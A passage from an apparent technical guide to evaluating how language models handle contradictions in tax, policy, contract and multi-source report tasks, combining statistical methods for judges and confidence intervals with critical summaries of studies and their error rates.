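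$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of responses that the judge passes, $q_1$ is the share of good responses it passes and $q_0$ is the share of bad responses it fails. In the legal example, $q_1$ is 61.2/72.0, or 0.85, and $q_0$ is 27.1/28.0, or 0.97. If the same judge passed 50% of another model's responses, the corrected score would be about 57%.

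The correction widens the margin of error, because the judge's error rates are estimates too. With 108 test responses, the uncorrected 50% has a margin of error of about 9 points. If the error rates come from 50 good and 50 bad responses that people graded, the margin for the corrected score is about 14 points, using Lee and colleagues' variance formula. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that small human-graded sets make the correction unstable. It also warns against using one set of error rates for several models, since a judge may be more accurate on one model's answers than on another's.

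Simple labels make judges more reliable. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a Llama 3.3 70B judge sorted models' reactions to disagreement into four outcomes. Even where two human experts agreed, the judge matched them only 45% of the time. When the researchers merged the four outcomes into two (whether the model kept or dropped its claim), it matched them 85% of the time. This favours scoring a contradiction test with separate yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the response state both filing statuses?" and "Does it say that they conflict?"

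Adding a second LLM judge does not replace human graders. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of European human rights cases, the LLM judges' scores were consistent with each other but correlated only weakly with the average human score (0.16 to 0.33). The human graders also disagreed on the exact scores for some criteria, which may explain part of the weak correlation.

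Judges can also credit the wrong discrepancy. In *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) planted 73 conflicting figures in the documents for 11 due-diligence tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 graded each report on two criteria per conflict: whether the report identified the discrepancy and whether it treated the numbers accurately. The researchers inspected the results and found three passes that the judge had awarded for a neighbouring comparison instead of the planted conflict. Such mistakes are understandable because each set of documents contained five to seven planted conflicts and many other figures.

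To reduce this risk, the tester can give the judge the planted pair and require it to quote the passage that justifies a pass. A script can then check that the quotation contains both conflicting values. The judge is still needed because a report may give both values without mentioning that they conflict.

A judge that receives the planted pair will rely on it, so the answer key has to be checked for errors beforehand. In the experiment with outdated standards, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 faulty answers when it had only the two summaries, but just one when it also had the faulty record. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9 and Gemma 4 26B from 13 to none. When warned that the record was incomplete, all the models except Gemma recovered most of the catches they had lost, but they also raised more false alarms than without the warning.

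Human spot checks should cover both passes and failures. If only 10% of responses pass, a random sample of 50 contains about five passes, too few to show whether the judge is lenient. Even if the checkers agree with all 30 passes in a sample of 30, the judge's error rate on passes could still be almost 10%. The checkers also need to see the planted pair, or they may overlook it, as reviewers often did in the study by Mantravadi and colleagues.

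### Repeated runs and small samples

A model can answer the same question differently each time. Sadowski and Chudziak ran every model three times, and the abstention and preservation rates had standard deviations of up to 4.2 points across runs. They consider three runs enough for only a rough indication of stability. Xu ran each item once and notes that the margins of error therefore don't cover variation between runs.

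*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends averaging the runs for each item and then calculating the margin of error across items. Treating 108 items with three runs each as 324 independent results would make the margin too small. More runs help only up to a point. If the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the items, two runs per item reduce the variance of the score by a third compared with one run, and four reduce it by half. No number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds, so any further reduction requires more items.

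Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness in a model's output, also makes the runs agree more. Miller advises against lowering it for this purpose because doing so can change the score. In one of his examples, the average rises from 67% at the normal setting to 75% at temperature zero. It is more sensible to test at the temperature the system will use in practice.

The usual margin of error, 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, is unreliable for small samples. Kimi K2.5 abstained on none of the 108 contradiction variants, for which the usual formula gives a margin of exactly zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. For a proportion $p$ among $n$ independent items, with $z = 1.96$, the 95% Wilson interval is

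$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 0 out of 108, the interval runs from 0% to 3.4%. The interval can be much wider for a small group. In the tax study, GPT-5 mini flagged 32% of the 21 contradictions about dependents, and the interval runs from 16% to 53%.

### Variants that share a source case

The Wilson formula assumes independent items, which the 108 tax variants from 59 cases are not. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent items the variants are worth:

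$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (\bar m - 1)\rho} = \frac{108}{1 + (1.83 - 1) \times 0.5} \approx 76$$

Here $\bar m$ is the average number of variants per case, 108/59, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same case. The value of 0.5 is an assumption, and a tester should estimate $\rho$ from the results. With 76 effective items instead of 108, the margin of error around a score of 50% grows from about 9 to 11 percentage points. The true effective number is probably below 76, because some cases supplied more variants than others, and larger groups lose more information. The correlation has less effect on the results for each type of contradiction, because almost all the variants within a type come from different cases.

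The loss can be much greater. The due-diligence study by Zhang and colleagues has 146 results for each model and way of dividing the work (73 conflicts, each run twice), but they come from only 11 tasks. At the same assumed correlation, they would be worth about 20 independent results. Miller found a similar effect in DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, where the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

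A tester can resample whole cases instead of assuming a correlation. For the tax set, a script draws 59 cases at random with replacement, keeps all the variants and runs of each case together, and recalculates the score. It repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. The library *evalci* (2026) includes a function for this. Resampling fails when the score is 0% or 100%, because every new sample gives the same score. In that case, the Wilson formula with the effective sample size is a reasonable substitute. For Kimi K2.5, it raises the upper limit from 3.4% to 4.8%.

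Comparing two models, or two versions of a system, takes less data if both answer the same items. The tester should then calculate the difference on each item instead of comparing two separate averages. If each average score has a standard error of 5 points and the two models' item scores correlate at 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 5 points, compared with 7.1 if they answer unrelated sets of items.

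With few items, it is simplest to count how many changed in each direction. For a single comparison, significance at the usual 5% level requires at least six changes in one direction if there are none in the other. Claude Opus 4.5 caught eight more outdated citations when the faulty record was labelled as an unverified note, and it missed none that it had caught without the label. Taken alone, that result has a p-value of 0.008. Shah and colleagues had planned twelve comparisons, however, and correcting for all of them raised the p-value to 0.062, which is not significant.

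## Errors in tax, policy and contract work

In compliance-style writing, models sometimes calculate or give a verdict as if a conflict didn't exist. They also report contradictions that an exception or a difference in scope would explain. The studies of these errors did not test the strongest models of December 2026, so their percentages are more useful for deciding what to test than for estimating how often the latest models make these errors.

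### Calculating through a conflict

Sadowski and Chudziak asked six models to calculate the tax from clean files, files with a missing fact and contradictory files, and averaged the results over three runs.

| Model | Clean files: correct | Missing fact: abstained | Missing fact: clean answer | Contradiction: abstained | Contradiction: clean answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 96.7% | 64.5% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 74.7% |
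| Qwen3.7-Plus | 93.4% | 27.4% | 0.9% | 14.8% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6% | 92.3% | 0.0% | 4.6% | 76.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 89.4% | 67.5% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.7% | 59.8% | 1.3% | 7.4% | 22.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.9% | 85.0% | 0.0% | 43.2% | 7.4% |

The first four models were accurate on clean files but abstained on only 0% to 15% of the contradictory files. On 63% to 76% of the contradictory files, they gave the clean file's answer, as if the second statement weren't there. They almost never did this when a fact was missing.

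That last contrast is weaker than it looks because, without Alice's income, a model can reach $6,621 only by guessing what she earned, whereas the contradictory file still contains every number in the original calculation. Abstention is a fairer comparison. All six models abstained more often on missing facts than on contradictions, by between 13 points for Qwen3.7-Plus and 88 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

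That difference may be partly because the missing facts were numbers and the contradictory ones were categories. A calculation can't proceed without an income, but a model given two filing statuses can pick one and continue.

The last two models' low figures for clean answers mostly reflect their poor accuracy on clean files. GPT-5.2's 22.5% is about three quarters of its 29.7% on clean files, and the ratio for GPT-5 mini is almost the same. GPT-5.2's typical error was also similar on both kinds of file, at 22% of the correct tax on contradictory files and 19% on clean ones. Its low figure is therefore weak evidence about whether it noticed the contradictions.

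However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abstained far more often on contradictory files than on clean ones (16.5%), so the contradictions, and not just general uncertainty, may have caused some of its abstentions.

### Mistaking an exception for a contradiction

Models used to look for contradictions in policies usually report too many. Policies often state a general rule in one clause and its exception in the next. A model that misses the exception may report a contradiction between the general rule and a clause elsewhere that the exception would have explained. It can make the same mistake with two rules for different people, such as a leave policy for faculty and a stricter one for temporary staff.

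CLASH, the system that As Sami and colleagues tested on workplace policies, deals with this in two stages. The first narrows down the pairs to compare, since the 1,755 clauses in the local government policies alone form about 1.5 million pairs:

1. A language model writes a sentence of context for each clause. For "The supervisor shall approve all requests", the sentence might explain that the requests are for vacation leave.
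2. A program converts each clause and its context into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then finds the 50 nearest clauses.
3. The model invents a clause that would contradict the original. The program ranks the 50 clauses again by their similarity to both the original and the invented clause, and keeps the top 25.
4. GPT-5 mini screens the remaining pairs and keeps any that might conflict.

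The third step is there because a contradictory clause shares the original's topic but reverses its meaning, so a search for similar text can rank it too low. If $e_c$ is the embedding of the original clause, $e_h$ that of the invented one and $e_x$ that of a candidate, the score is

$$\text{score}(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(e_c, e_x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(e_h, e_x)$$

The first stage kept 490 pairs from the local government policies, including 92 of the 100 planted contradictions. It kept 844 pairs from the university policies, including all 50 planted contradictions. In the second stage, a model rereads each pair with the five clauses before and after each clause, and decides whether the two conflict. The next table compares this with showing the model only the two clauses.

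| Model | Policies | Clauses alone: found / false alarms | With context: found / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Local government | 81 / 29 | 76 / 5 |
| GPT-5.1 | University | 43 / 29 | 43 / 6 |
| Mistral Large | Local government | 77 / 48 | 71 / 19 |
| Mistral Large | University | 40 / 37 | 40 / 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Local government | 74 / 31 | 69 / 14 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | University | 40 / 46 | 41 / 44 |
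| Phi-4 | Local government | 92 / 214 | 65 / 9 |
| Phi-4 | University | 50 / 506 | 32 / 13 |

Adding the surrounding clauses cut GPT-5.1's false alarms on the local government policies from 29 to 5. Phi-4, a small model, had accepted every scored pair when it saw only the two clauses. Llama 4 Maverick barely improved on the university policies. Widening the context from five clauses on each side to ten raised its precision there from 48% to 72%, but lowered its recall on the local government policies from 69% to 62%. A tester therefore can't assume that one amount of context suits every collection.

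The university policies also tested for confusion between groups of people, since a rule for faculty can't contradict a rule for staff. Pairs that mixed the two groups made up 15.4% of the pairs the search produced and 19.8% of those left after GPT-5 mini's screening, so the screening removed a smaller share of them than of other pairs. In the second stage, almost none of the false alarms mixed the two groups.

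Reasoning about context can clear up false alarms, but it can also lead a model to dismiss real contradictions. GPT-5.1 missed 24 of the local government contradictions. Eight never reached it, and it rejected the other 16, mostly because it decided that the two clauses governed different situations. The best F1 score fell from 0.84 to 0.69 when As Sami and colleagues let the model search for more text itself. One of their explanations is that the extra text gave the model irrelevant reasons to dismiss a conflict.

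False alarms were even more common with real police rules. In *Policy Central*, Baker, Kuo and Pollas (2026) describe a system that a US police department is trying out to find conflicting and duplicate rules. They tested it on 302 pairs of passages from the department's policies, 26 of them labelled as conflicts. In the easier of two tests, the system received one section of a policy and a list of 16 rules that included the one to compare it with. Claude Haiku picked out possible matches and Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked them. The system found 23 of the 26 conflicts but also reported 34 that were not labelled as conflicts, a precision of 40%.

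Precision would be lower in practice, because conflicts are rarer in a whole policy library than in this test. Baker and colleagues calculate that precision would drop to about 6% if conflicts were ten times rarer. In their prompt for another version of the system, they warn against treating compatible rules as conflicting. For example, if one rule requires an officer to notify a supervisor and another requires notifying the watch commander, the officer can notify both.

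Some of the labels may contain a similar mistake. In one prompt, Baker and colleagues describe a 20-hour minimum and a 16-hour minimum as a contradiction, and give report deadlines of 4 and 24 hours as an example of a conflict. In both cases, following the stricter rule also satisfies the other. GPT-5.6 Sol assigned the labels, a Claude Opus model challenged them, and people checked only the disputed ones. Police experts therefore haven't confirmed that all 26 pairs are strict contradictions.

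### Missing a conflict between two passages

On the local government policies, the models in the second stage of CLASH found 82% to 94% of the contradictions within one document but only 55% to 59% of those between two. The gap was smaller on the university policies, where they found 85% to 89% within one document and 74% to 83% between two. The rewording of the clauses in separate documents may explain part of the gap.

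The police study partly supports that explanation. When its system had to find related passages of all kinds, including duplicates, it recovered 54% of the pairs that spanned two documents and 38% of the pairs within one. So a document boundary doesn't always make a pair harder to find.

How much the system had to search made a bigger difference in the police study. In the harder test, it compared the section with every rule in the other passage's document, an average of 614 instead of 16, and found 16 of the 26 conflicts, down from 23. Of the ten it missed, the first model overlooked six and the second mislabelled four. With so few conflicts, the 95% interval for the detection rate in this test runs from about 43% to 78%. The test still supplied the right section of one document, so a search of the whole library could do worse.

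Search by similar wording also misses conflicts. Under one rule, narcotics officers never wear a uniform off duty, while another requires a uniform on extra-duty jobs. Neither passage was among the 20 nearest to the other. For the conflicts that Baker and colleagues could test this way, the conflicting passage was among the ten nearest only 57% of the time.

A newer model doesn't necessarily help. When the researchers replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the easier test, Claude Sonnet 5 found 18 conflicts, GPT-5.6 Terra found 21 and Claude Opus 4.8 found only 11. Opus 4.8 was the best at recognising unrelated pairs, so it may have been less likely to label any pair a conflict. The researchers had also tuned the prompt for Sonnet 4.5. An organisation that changes the model should repeat the test with both conflicting and non-conflicting pairs.

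CLASH found five contradictions in unaltered published policies, three of which have already come up: the two forms for one discrimination report, the rule on pay rises during unpaid leave and the hiring priority of military spouses. The fourth concerns dismissal at the university. One regulation says an employee without permanent status may be dismissed "without the right to grieve such action", while another lets such employees file a grievance if someone misapplies a regulation. The two regulations conflict when the dismissal itself misapplies a regulation.

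The fifth is in the US defence department manual. One volume requires a "Fully Successful" rating for a performance bonus, and another requires "Achieved Expectations" with every performance element met. This is the least certain of the five because, on those words alone, a manager could comply with both volumes by paying only employees who meet both standards. Four models voted on every candidate, and As Sami and colleagues then checked the shortlist against the original documents. Only two of the 30 candidates from the defence manual remained.

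### Flagging almost everything

The simplest way to review a policy is to give a model the whole document and ask for every contradiction. In a test by As Sami and colleagues, Mistral Large and Llama 4 Maverick reviewed one document at a time this way. They found over 90% of the planted contradictions, but fewer than 14% of their reports were correct. A reviewer would have had to dismiss seven or eight false reports for each real one.

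The largest contract study has the same problem, although its headline scores hide it. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) describes a test set of more than 7,500 altered contracts. The exact count is 7,514, but many are versions of the same contract, since 2,803 of them come from ContractNLI, a collection of only 607 non-disclosure agreements. Gemini 2.0 Flash planted an average of about three flaws in each version. The flaws are ambiguities, omissions, misused terms, structural faults and inconsistencies, either within the contract or between the contract and the law. Only the inconsistencies are contradictions by definition.

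The researchers asked four models whether a document contained any discrepancy. The next table gives the results for internal inconsistencies in commercial contracts from the CUAD dataset. The paper doesn't report how often the models flagged unaltered contracts, but that rate can be calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall it does report.

| Model | Flagged altered copies | Flagged originals (calculated) | Precision |
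|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.1% | about 95% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80.5% | about 74% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.8% | about 88% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51.7% | about 83% | 38.4% |

Roy Choudhury and colleagues rank Gemini 2.5 Flash first overall for its high F1 scores, but answering "yes" every time would have scored about as well. Three of the four models flagged the original contracts more often than the copies with planted flaws. Failing to detect the planted flaws can't explain this, because a model that missed them would flag both versions at the same rate. Some flags on the originals may be correct, since real contracts contain ambiguities and omissions, but the altered copies should contain most of the same faults. The cause could be an error in the set-up or scoring, so the scores are weak evidence of how well these models detect contradictions.

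The figures for human review are also inconsistent. According to the paper, three reviewers checked 25% of the planted flaws, or 13,275. But the test set has 23,955 flaws, so 13,275 is 55% of them.

In a separate task, the models had to locate each flaw, explain it and name any law it broke. LLM judges usually scored the explanations around 4 out of 5 for clarity but only 1.4 to 2.6 for completeness. Even the best model named the right law less than 14% of the time, so a clear explanation of a supposed legal conflict doesn't show that the legal reference is correct.

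Narrower questions give better results. In another test of CLASH, As Sami and colleagues used 52 non-disclosure agreements from ContractNLI, in which human annotators had marked 409 contradictions. The system compared the clauses with fixed statements, such as one that the recipient may keep some confidential information after returning the rest. GPT-5.1 found 333 of the contradictions and raised only three false alarms. The fixed statements made the task easier by specifying what to look for, but the labels are also more dependable than those in CLAUSE.

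### Trusting an altered rule

The rule itself can be wrong, for instance because someone tampered with it or a search tool returned a bad copy. If the model learned the real law in training, this is a context-memory conflict.

In *Safer Policy Compliance with Dynamic Epistemic Fallback*, Imperial and Tayyar Madabushi (2026) ran tests with copies of HIPAA and the GDPR that they had weakened in two ways. Some changes made a duty optional, such as replacing "shall maintain a record" with "may optionally maintain a record". Others relaxed the consent rules, for example by replacing "explicit consent" with "at least an informal consent".

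Three models then judged whether the conduct in 272 HIPAA cases and 307 GDPR cases was compliant. GPT-5.2 read their reasoning and recorded two things: whether the model expressed doubt about the text, and whether it set the text aside and relied on its own knowledge. The researchers also tried adding one of three one-sentence cues to the prompt. The mildest asks for a general consistency check, the second asks whether the rules fit what the field would expect, and the strongest tells the model to check the text against its own knowledge. The GDPR results were as follows:

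| Change | Model | Doubted the text: no cue / strongest cue | Set it aside: no cue / strongest cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty made optional | DeepSeek-R1 | 89.0% / 100% | 3.4% / 83.0% |
| Duty made optional | Qwen3 30B | 25.4% / 50.0% | 7.6% / 17.0% |
| Duty made optional | GPT-5 mini | 21.2% / 98.3% | 2.5% / 92.4% |
| Consent relaxed | DeepSeek-R1 | 29.7% / 97.9% | 2.1% / 59.0% |
| Consent relaxed | Qwen3 30B | 3.2% / 5.8% | 2.1% / 4.3% |
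| Consent relaxed | GPT-5 mini | 1.1% / 23.9% | 0.5% / 23.4% |

The 100% detection rate in the paper's abstract is the top right-hand figure for doubt, and DeepSeek-R1 had already reached 89% without a cue. The adjacent figure is more worrying: DeepSeek-R1 nearly always doubted the text but set it aside in only 3.4% of cases, so someone who read only its verdict would seldom have learned about the doubt.

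Without a cue, the models' output expressed doubt about the altered HIPAA text in at most 1.5% of cases. The strongest cue raised this rate to 59% or 72% for DeepSeek-R1, depending on the type of change, but the rate stayed below 9% for the other two models.

Several features of the study make the rates hard to generalise. Some altered sentences are awkwardly worded, such as "may implement, but not strictly required, appropriate technical and organisational measures", so a model may have reacted to the grammar. OpenAI shows only a summary of GPT-5 mini's reasoning, which may omit doubts expressed in the full reasoning. The researchers checked 89 passages that GPT-5.2 had marked as expressing doubt and agreed with 91% of them, but that check can't reveal doubts that GPT-5.2 missed.

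False alarms were rare. When given the correct GDPR text, the models expressed doubt in 1.6% of cases without a cue and in an average of 2.8% with one. But Imperial and Tayyar Madabushi assume that the law has one correct version and that the model has learned it. After a real amendment, the strongest cue could lead a model to reject the current law in favour of the old one. The cue also can't help with a company's internal policy that wasn't in the model's training data.

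An altered law can do much more damage when every question depends on it. For *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one EU law affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. Models answered the questions from memory, then with the authentic documents, and then with altered ones. The prompt allowed them to discount documents that seemed misleading.

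| Model | From memory | Authentic documents | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |

Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the altered documents led the two larger models to particular wrong answers rather than random ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash must have gotten many questions wrong that it could answer correctly without a document. The larger models also made the best use of the authentic documents, so a model that reads more accurately may be easier to mislead with a false text.

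The test's design partly explains this result. The alterations were meant to lead a careful reader to the wrong conclusion, and none of the four options let the model report a problem with the documents. A lawyer without access to the official text might have chosen the same answers. The failure would be clearer if the models had been able to report a problem.

Altering only part of the text was almost as harmful. GPT-OSS 20B scored 88.4% with authentic documents. Its accuracy fell to 35.7% when Molfetta and colleagues altered a fifth of the passages, and to 14.8% when they altered all of them. With a fifth altered, most of the text was still authentic, but the study doesn't show how often it contradicted the altered part.

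### Citing a rule that doesn't affect the verdict

A compliance answer often cites a clause, and a reviewer may take the citation as proof that the model applied that clause. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested this assumption by asking about two different rules on the same facts. In the contract version, they had a model read a non-disclosure agreement and judge whether it contained a certain obligation, then asked about an unrelated obligation using the same agreement.

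The prompt required the six models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, to name the obligation they were asked about, and they did so in 70% to 100% of their answers. In 12 of the 30 agreements, the correct verdict differed between the two obligations, but the models changed their verdict in only 50% to 67% of those 12. In the rest, they gave the same verdict for both obligations, so one of the two had to be wrong even if the reasoning named the right obligation.

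Twelve agreements are too few to rank the models, and the swap changes the question as well as the rule. Sadhu and colleagues also replaced the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe" in excerpts from US court decisions, and the models changed their answer at most 21.7% of the time. That result is weaker evidence of an error, because the models may have been able to find the answer from the rest of the excerpt.

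The contract experiment suggests a check that is useful for contradictions too. Suppose a model cites page 4 when it answers that staff must delete a customer's records on 31 March. If it gives the same date after the tester removes page 4 and leaves only the one-year rule on page 19, then page 4 was not the reason for the date.

### Errors and the tests that expose them

| Error | How it looks on the page | Test that exposes it |
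|---|---|---|
| Calculating through a conflict | A plausible figure with no comment | Run the clean input and its contradiction variant, and record the correct answer under each statement |
| Mistaking an exception for a contradiction | "Page 2 bans gifts, but page 7 accepts a $40 gift", with no mention of the exception on page 3 | Use a defeasible conflict, with and without the clause that contains the exception |
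| Confusing groups of people | Two leave rules reported as a conflict, although one covers faculty and the other staff | Include parallel rules for separate groups among the clean inputs |
| Explaining away a real conflict | "These rules cover different situations", with a distinction that the text doesn't make | State in both rules that they cover the same people and records |
| Missing a conflict during a search | A report that finds no conflicts | Supply the two passages alone, then hide the same passages in the full collection |
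| Flagging almost everything | A long list of issues, most of them minor or false | Include as many clean documents as contradictory ones and report the false-flag rate |
| Trusting an altered rule | A confident verdict that quotes the altered wording | Use the authentic and altered rule on cases where the change reverses the verdict |
| Noticing a problem but ignoring it | Reasoning that calls the wording odd, followed by a verdict that relies on it | Score the reasoning and the verdict separately |
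| Citing a rule that doesn't affect the verdict | The right page number beside an unsupported verdict | Swap or remove the rule so that the correct verdict changes |

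## Errors in reports written from several sources

In the studies below, models seldom set out both sides of a conflict, even though a report has room for both. They mostly left the conflict out or stated one side as fact. As in the compliance studies, few of the models tested come close to the strongest models of December 2026.

### Leaving the conflict out

The November 2026 due-diligence study by Zhang and colleagues has the most detailed evidence on this error. They took 11 tasks in which an AI agent reads a directory of company documents and writes a report on the red flags. To plant each of the 73 conflicts, they picked a number that appeared in several documents and changed it in some of them. The agents got the ordinary instructions, with no hint that anyone had altered the files. A report passed only if it flagged the discrepancy, said the figures needed to be reconciled and treated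 the comparison accurately.

Many AI systems now split a large job among several agents. A lead agent hands out the work, workers read their share of the documents, and the lead combines what they send back. Zhang and colleagues compared three arrangements:

- No delegation: one agent reads the documents and writes the report.
- Optional delegation: the lead can read documents itself, create workers or do both.
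- Required delegation: workers read the documents in separate portions, and the lead writes the report without opening any source document.

GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 did every task twice under each arrangement, which gave 438 results per arrangement. Average spending was about the same in all three arrangements.

To see where conflicts disappeared, the researchers calculated **Pair Recall**, the share of planted conflicts for which both figures are present at a given stage of the work:

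$$\text{Pair Recall} = \frac{a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2 + \dots + a_N b_N}{N}$$

For each of the $N$ results, $a$ is 1 if the first figure is present at that stage and 0 otherwise, and $b$ is the same for the second figure. A result with only one of its two figures scores 0, because one figure alone cannot show a conflict. The first three rows below are Pair Recall, and the last is the detection rate.

| Stage | No delegation | Optional | Required |
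|---|---|---|---|
| The agents had read both figures | 50.2% | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| The lead had both figures | 50.2% | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| The report contained both figures | 18.3% | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| The report flagged the conflict | 16.2% | 24.2% | 13.2% |

Requiring the agents to delegate led them to read more of the conflicting pairs, but the reports flagged fewer of them. Of 438 results, the workers read both figures in 301, the lead received both in 107, and the report flagged the conflict in 58.

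The paper illustrates the loss with a made-up company, CorpX, whose documents disagree about its 2025 revenue. Say one gives $40 million and the other $46 million. A single agent that opens both documents sees both numbers. Under required delegation, one worker may read the first document and report $40 million, while another reads the second and leaves revenue out of its summary. Nothing in the second document looks wrong on its own, so that worker has no reason to mention the figure. Both summaries can be accurate, but the lead then writes $40 million and the reader never learns about the other number.

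The data fit this explanation. When the two figures went to different workers, the workers failed to pass on at least one of them 73.2% of the time. When one worker had read both, this still happened 50.5% of the time.

Even when both figures reached the lead, the report often failed to flag the conflict. It flagged 72.2% of conflicts when both figures came from the same worker, but only 17.1% when they came from different workers. This gap probably exaggerates how badly leads compare separate messages. A worker may send both figures because it has noticed that they disagree, in which case the lead only has to repeat the point.

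A fairer comparison uses the same conflicts with and without delegation. When one worker had read both figures, the delegated reports flagged 34.2% of the conflicts, while a single agent working alone flagged 22.5% of the same conflicts. When the figures were split between workers, the delegated reports flagged 10.0% and the single agent flagged 18.9%. The workers' own choices still helped determine which conflicts fell into which group. A cleaner experiment would randomly assign the two documents to either one worker or two.

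The single agent also lost pairs of figures, although it had no hand-off, so the hand-off can't explain all of the loss. The agent read both figures in 220 of its 438 results, but both appeared in the report in only 80. It therefore lost nearly two thirds of the pairs between reading and writing. Anyone testing a system without workers should expect most of the loss at that step.

The pooled percentages also hide differences between the models:

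| Model | No delegation: read both / flagged | Optional: read both / flagged | Required: read both / flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.9% / 15.8% | 67.1% / 23.3% | 78.8% / 10.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 59.6% / 17.1% | 65.1% / 19.2% | 61.6% / 11.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 21.2% / 15.8% | 56.2% / 30.1% | 65.8% / 17.8% |

Required delegation lowered detection for the two GPT models and slightly raised it for Claude Haiku 5.5, which read far fewer of the pairs when it worked alone. Detection was highest for all three models when delegation was optional. However, the GPT models created workers in fewer than half of the optional runs, and their workers passed on both figures for only one conflict in 146. The GPT results for optional delegation therefore come mostly from a lead that read the documents itself.

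The headline comparison may be weak evidence. The drop from 16.2% to 13.2% is a difference of only 13 results, all from the same 11 tasks, so it could be chance. The fall in Pair Recall from 68.7% to 24.4% is far too large to be chance. Required delegation also changes several things at once, since it forces the lead to use workers, divides up the documents and bars the lead from reading them.

### Choosing one side without saying so

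A report that gives CorpX's revenue as $40 million and links to a document with that figure passes an ordinary citation check. In *Conflict Blindness*, Kurfalı (2026) uses the title as the name for what this report calls silent selection, and contrasts it with hallucination. A hallucinated answer has no support in the text, but a silently selected one is supported by part of it, so tools that look for unsupported claims will miss it.

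Two experiments measure how often models do this and what affects the choice. Both hide short statements in a long text, a method researchers call a needle in a haystack. The first, *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack* (Kurfalı and Östling, 2025), puts three incompatible statements into about 5,000 words of Wikipedia text. For example, the text might give Dralveth, Fyrundell and Zequarith as the capital of Xaltruvia. All the names are invented, so no answer is correct and a model can't rely on memory.

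On average, the ten models in the main test gave a single name in 82.6% of their answers, mentioned more than one in 14.2%, and declined or expressed uncertainty in 3.1%. The single-name rate ranged from 64.6% for Qwen2.5-32B to 98.2% for Gemma 2 9B. The ten were mostly small open-weight models, plus GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano. In a trial with 50 of the texts, the larger GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 consistently detected the contradiction and usually declined to commit to one answer. Kurfalı and Östling then dropped those two, partly to save money, so the main percentages exclude the best performers.

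Repetition had the most consistent effect on which name a model chose. The researchers express this effect as an odds ratio, where 1 means no effect. Based on the probabilities that the models assigned to each name, stating a name five times instead of once multiplied the odds of choosing it by 63 for Llama 3.1 8B and by 2.3 for Llama 3.3 70B. Repetition still strongly affected the larger model's written answers, where the ratio was 138 among answers that gave a single name.

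The evidence for a recency bias is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Recency here means a late position in the text, not a late publication date. The abstract lists it among the "strong and consistent biases", but the results show no general preference for later statements, and Kurfalı repeated in 2026 that there is no universal rule.

The layout of the text mattered more. When the three names stood together at the start, Gemma 2 9B's odds of choosing the third were 0.12 times its odds of choosing the first. When the names were near the end and some distance apart, multiplying the published coefficients gives a ratio of about 7.8. The same calculation gives a ratio above 1 for all eight open-weight models in that layout, though only 1.3 for Llama 3.3 70B. One possible reason is that the question came after the text, so the last name was closest to the question.

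Even a name's appearance affected the model's choice. With the other factors at their baseline settings, Llama 3.1 8B's odds of choosing Zequarith were 0.08 times its odds of choosing Dralveth. A tester who always puts the same value in the same place could easily mistake a bias against one name for position bias. Rotating the values through every position avoids this.

When a model does explain its choice, the explanation may not describe a stable rule. Qwen2.5-32B was given two versions of the same document, arranged differently. Its explanation for one answer was, in effect, that the later statement counted, while its explanation for the other cited the more frequent statement.

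### How the instructions and the language affect the choice

*Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* reports a larger experiment by the same two researchers on newer models. They inserted two conflicting names into each collection of up to 34 news articles. For example, one article might name John Delcroft as the original singer of an invented band, while another might name John Pikehart. Each collection mixed two languages, chosen from Chinese, English, German, Russian and Turkish.

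GPT-5.2 gave both conflicting names in none of its 2,400 answers on collections of about 1,000 words, and in 13 of 2,400 on collections of about 25,000 words. The other eleven models all stayed below 1% at both lengths. But the prompt required an answer with only the full name, so a model that followed it could hardly report a conflict.

The researchers therefore repeated part of the test without that sentence, this time including collections in a single language:

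| Model and length | Both names, with the instruction | Both names, without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, 1,000 words | 2 of 3,000 | 1,113 of 3,000 (37%) |
| GPT-5 nano, 1,000 words | 1 of 3,000 | 367 of 3,000 (12%) |
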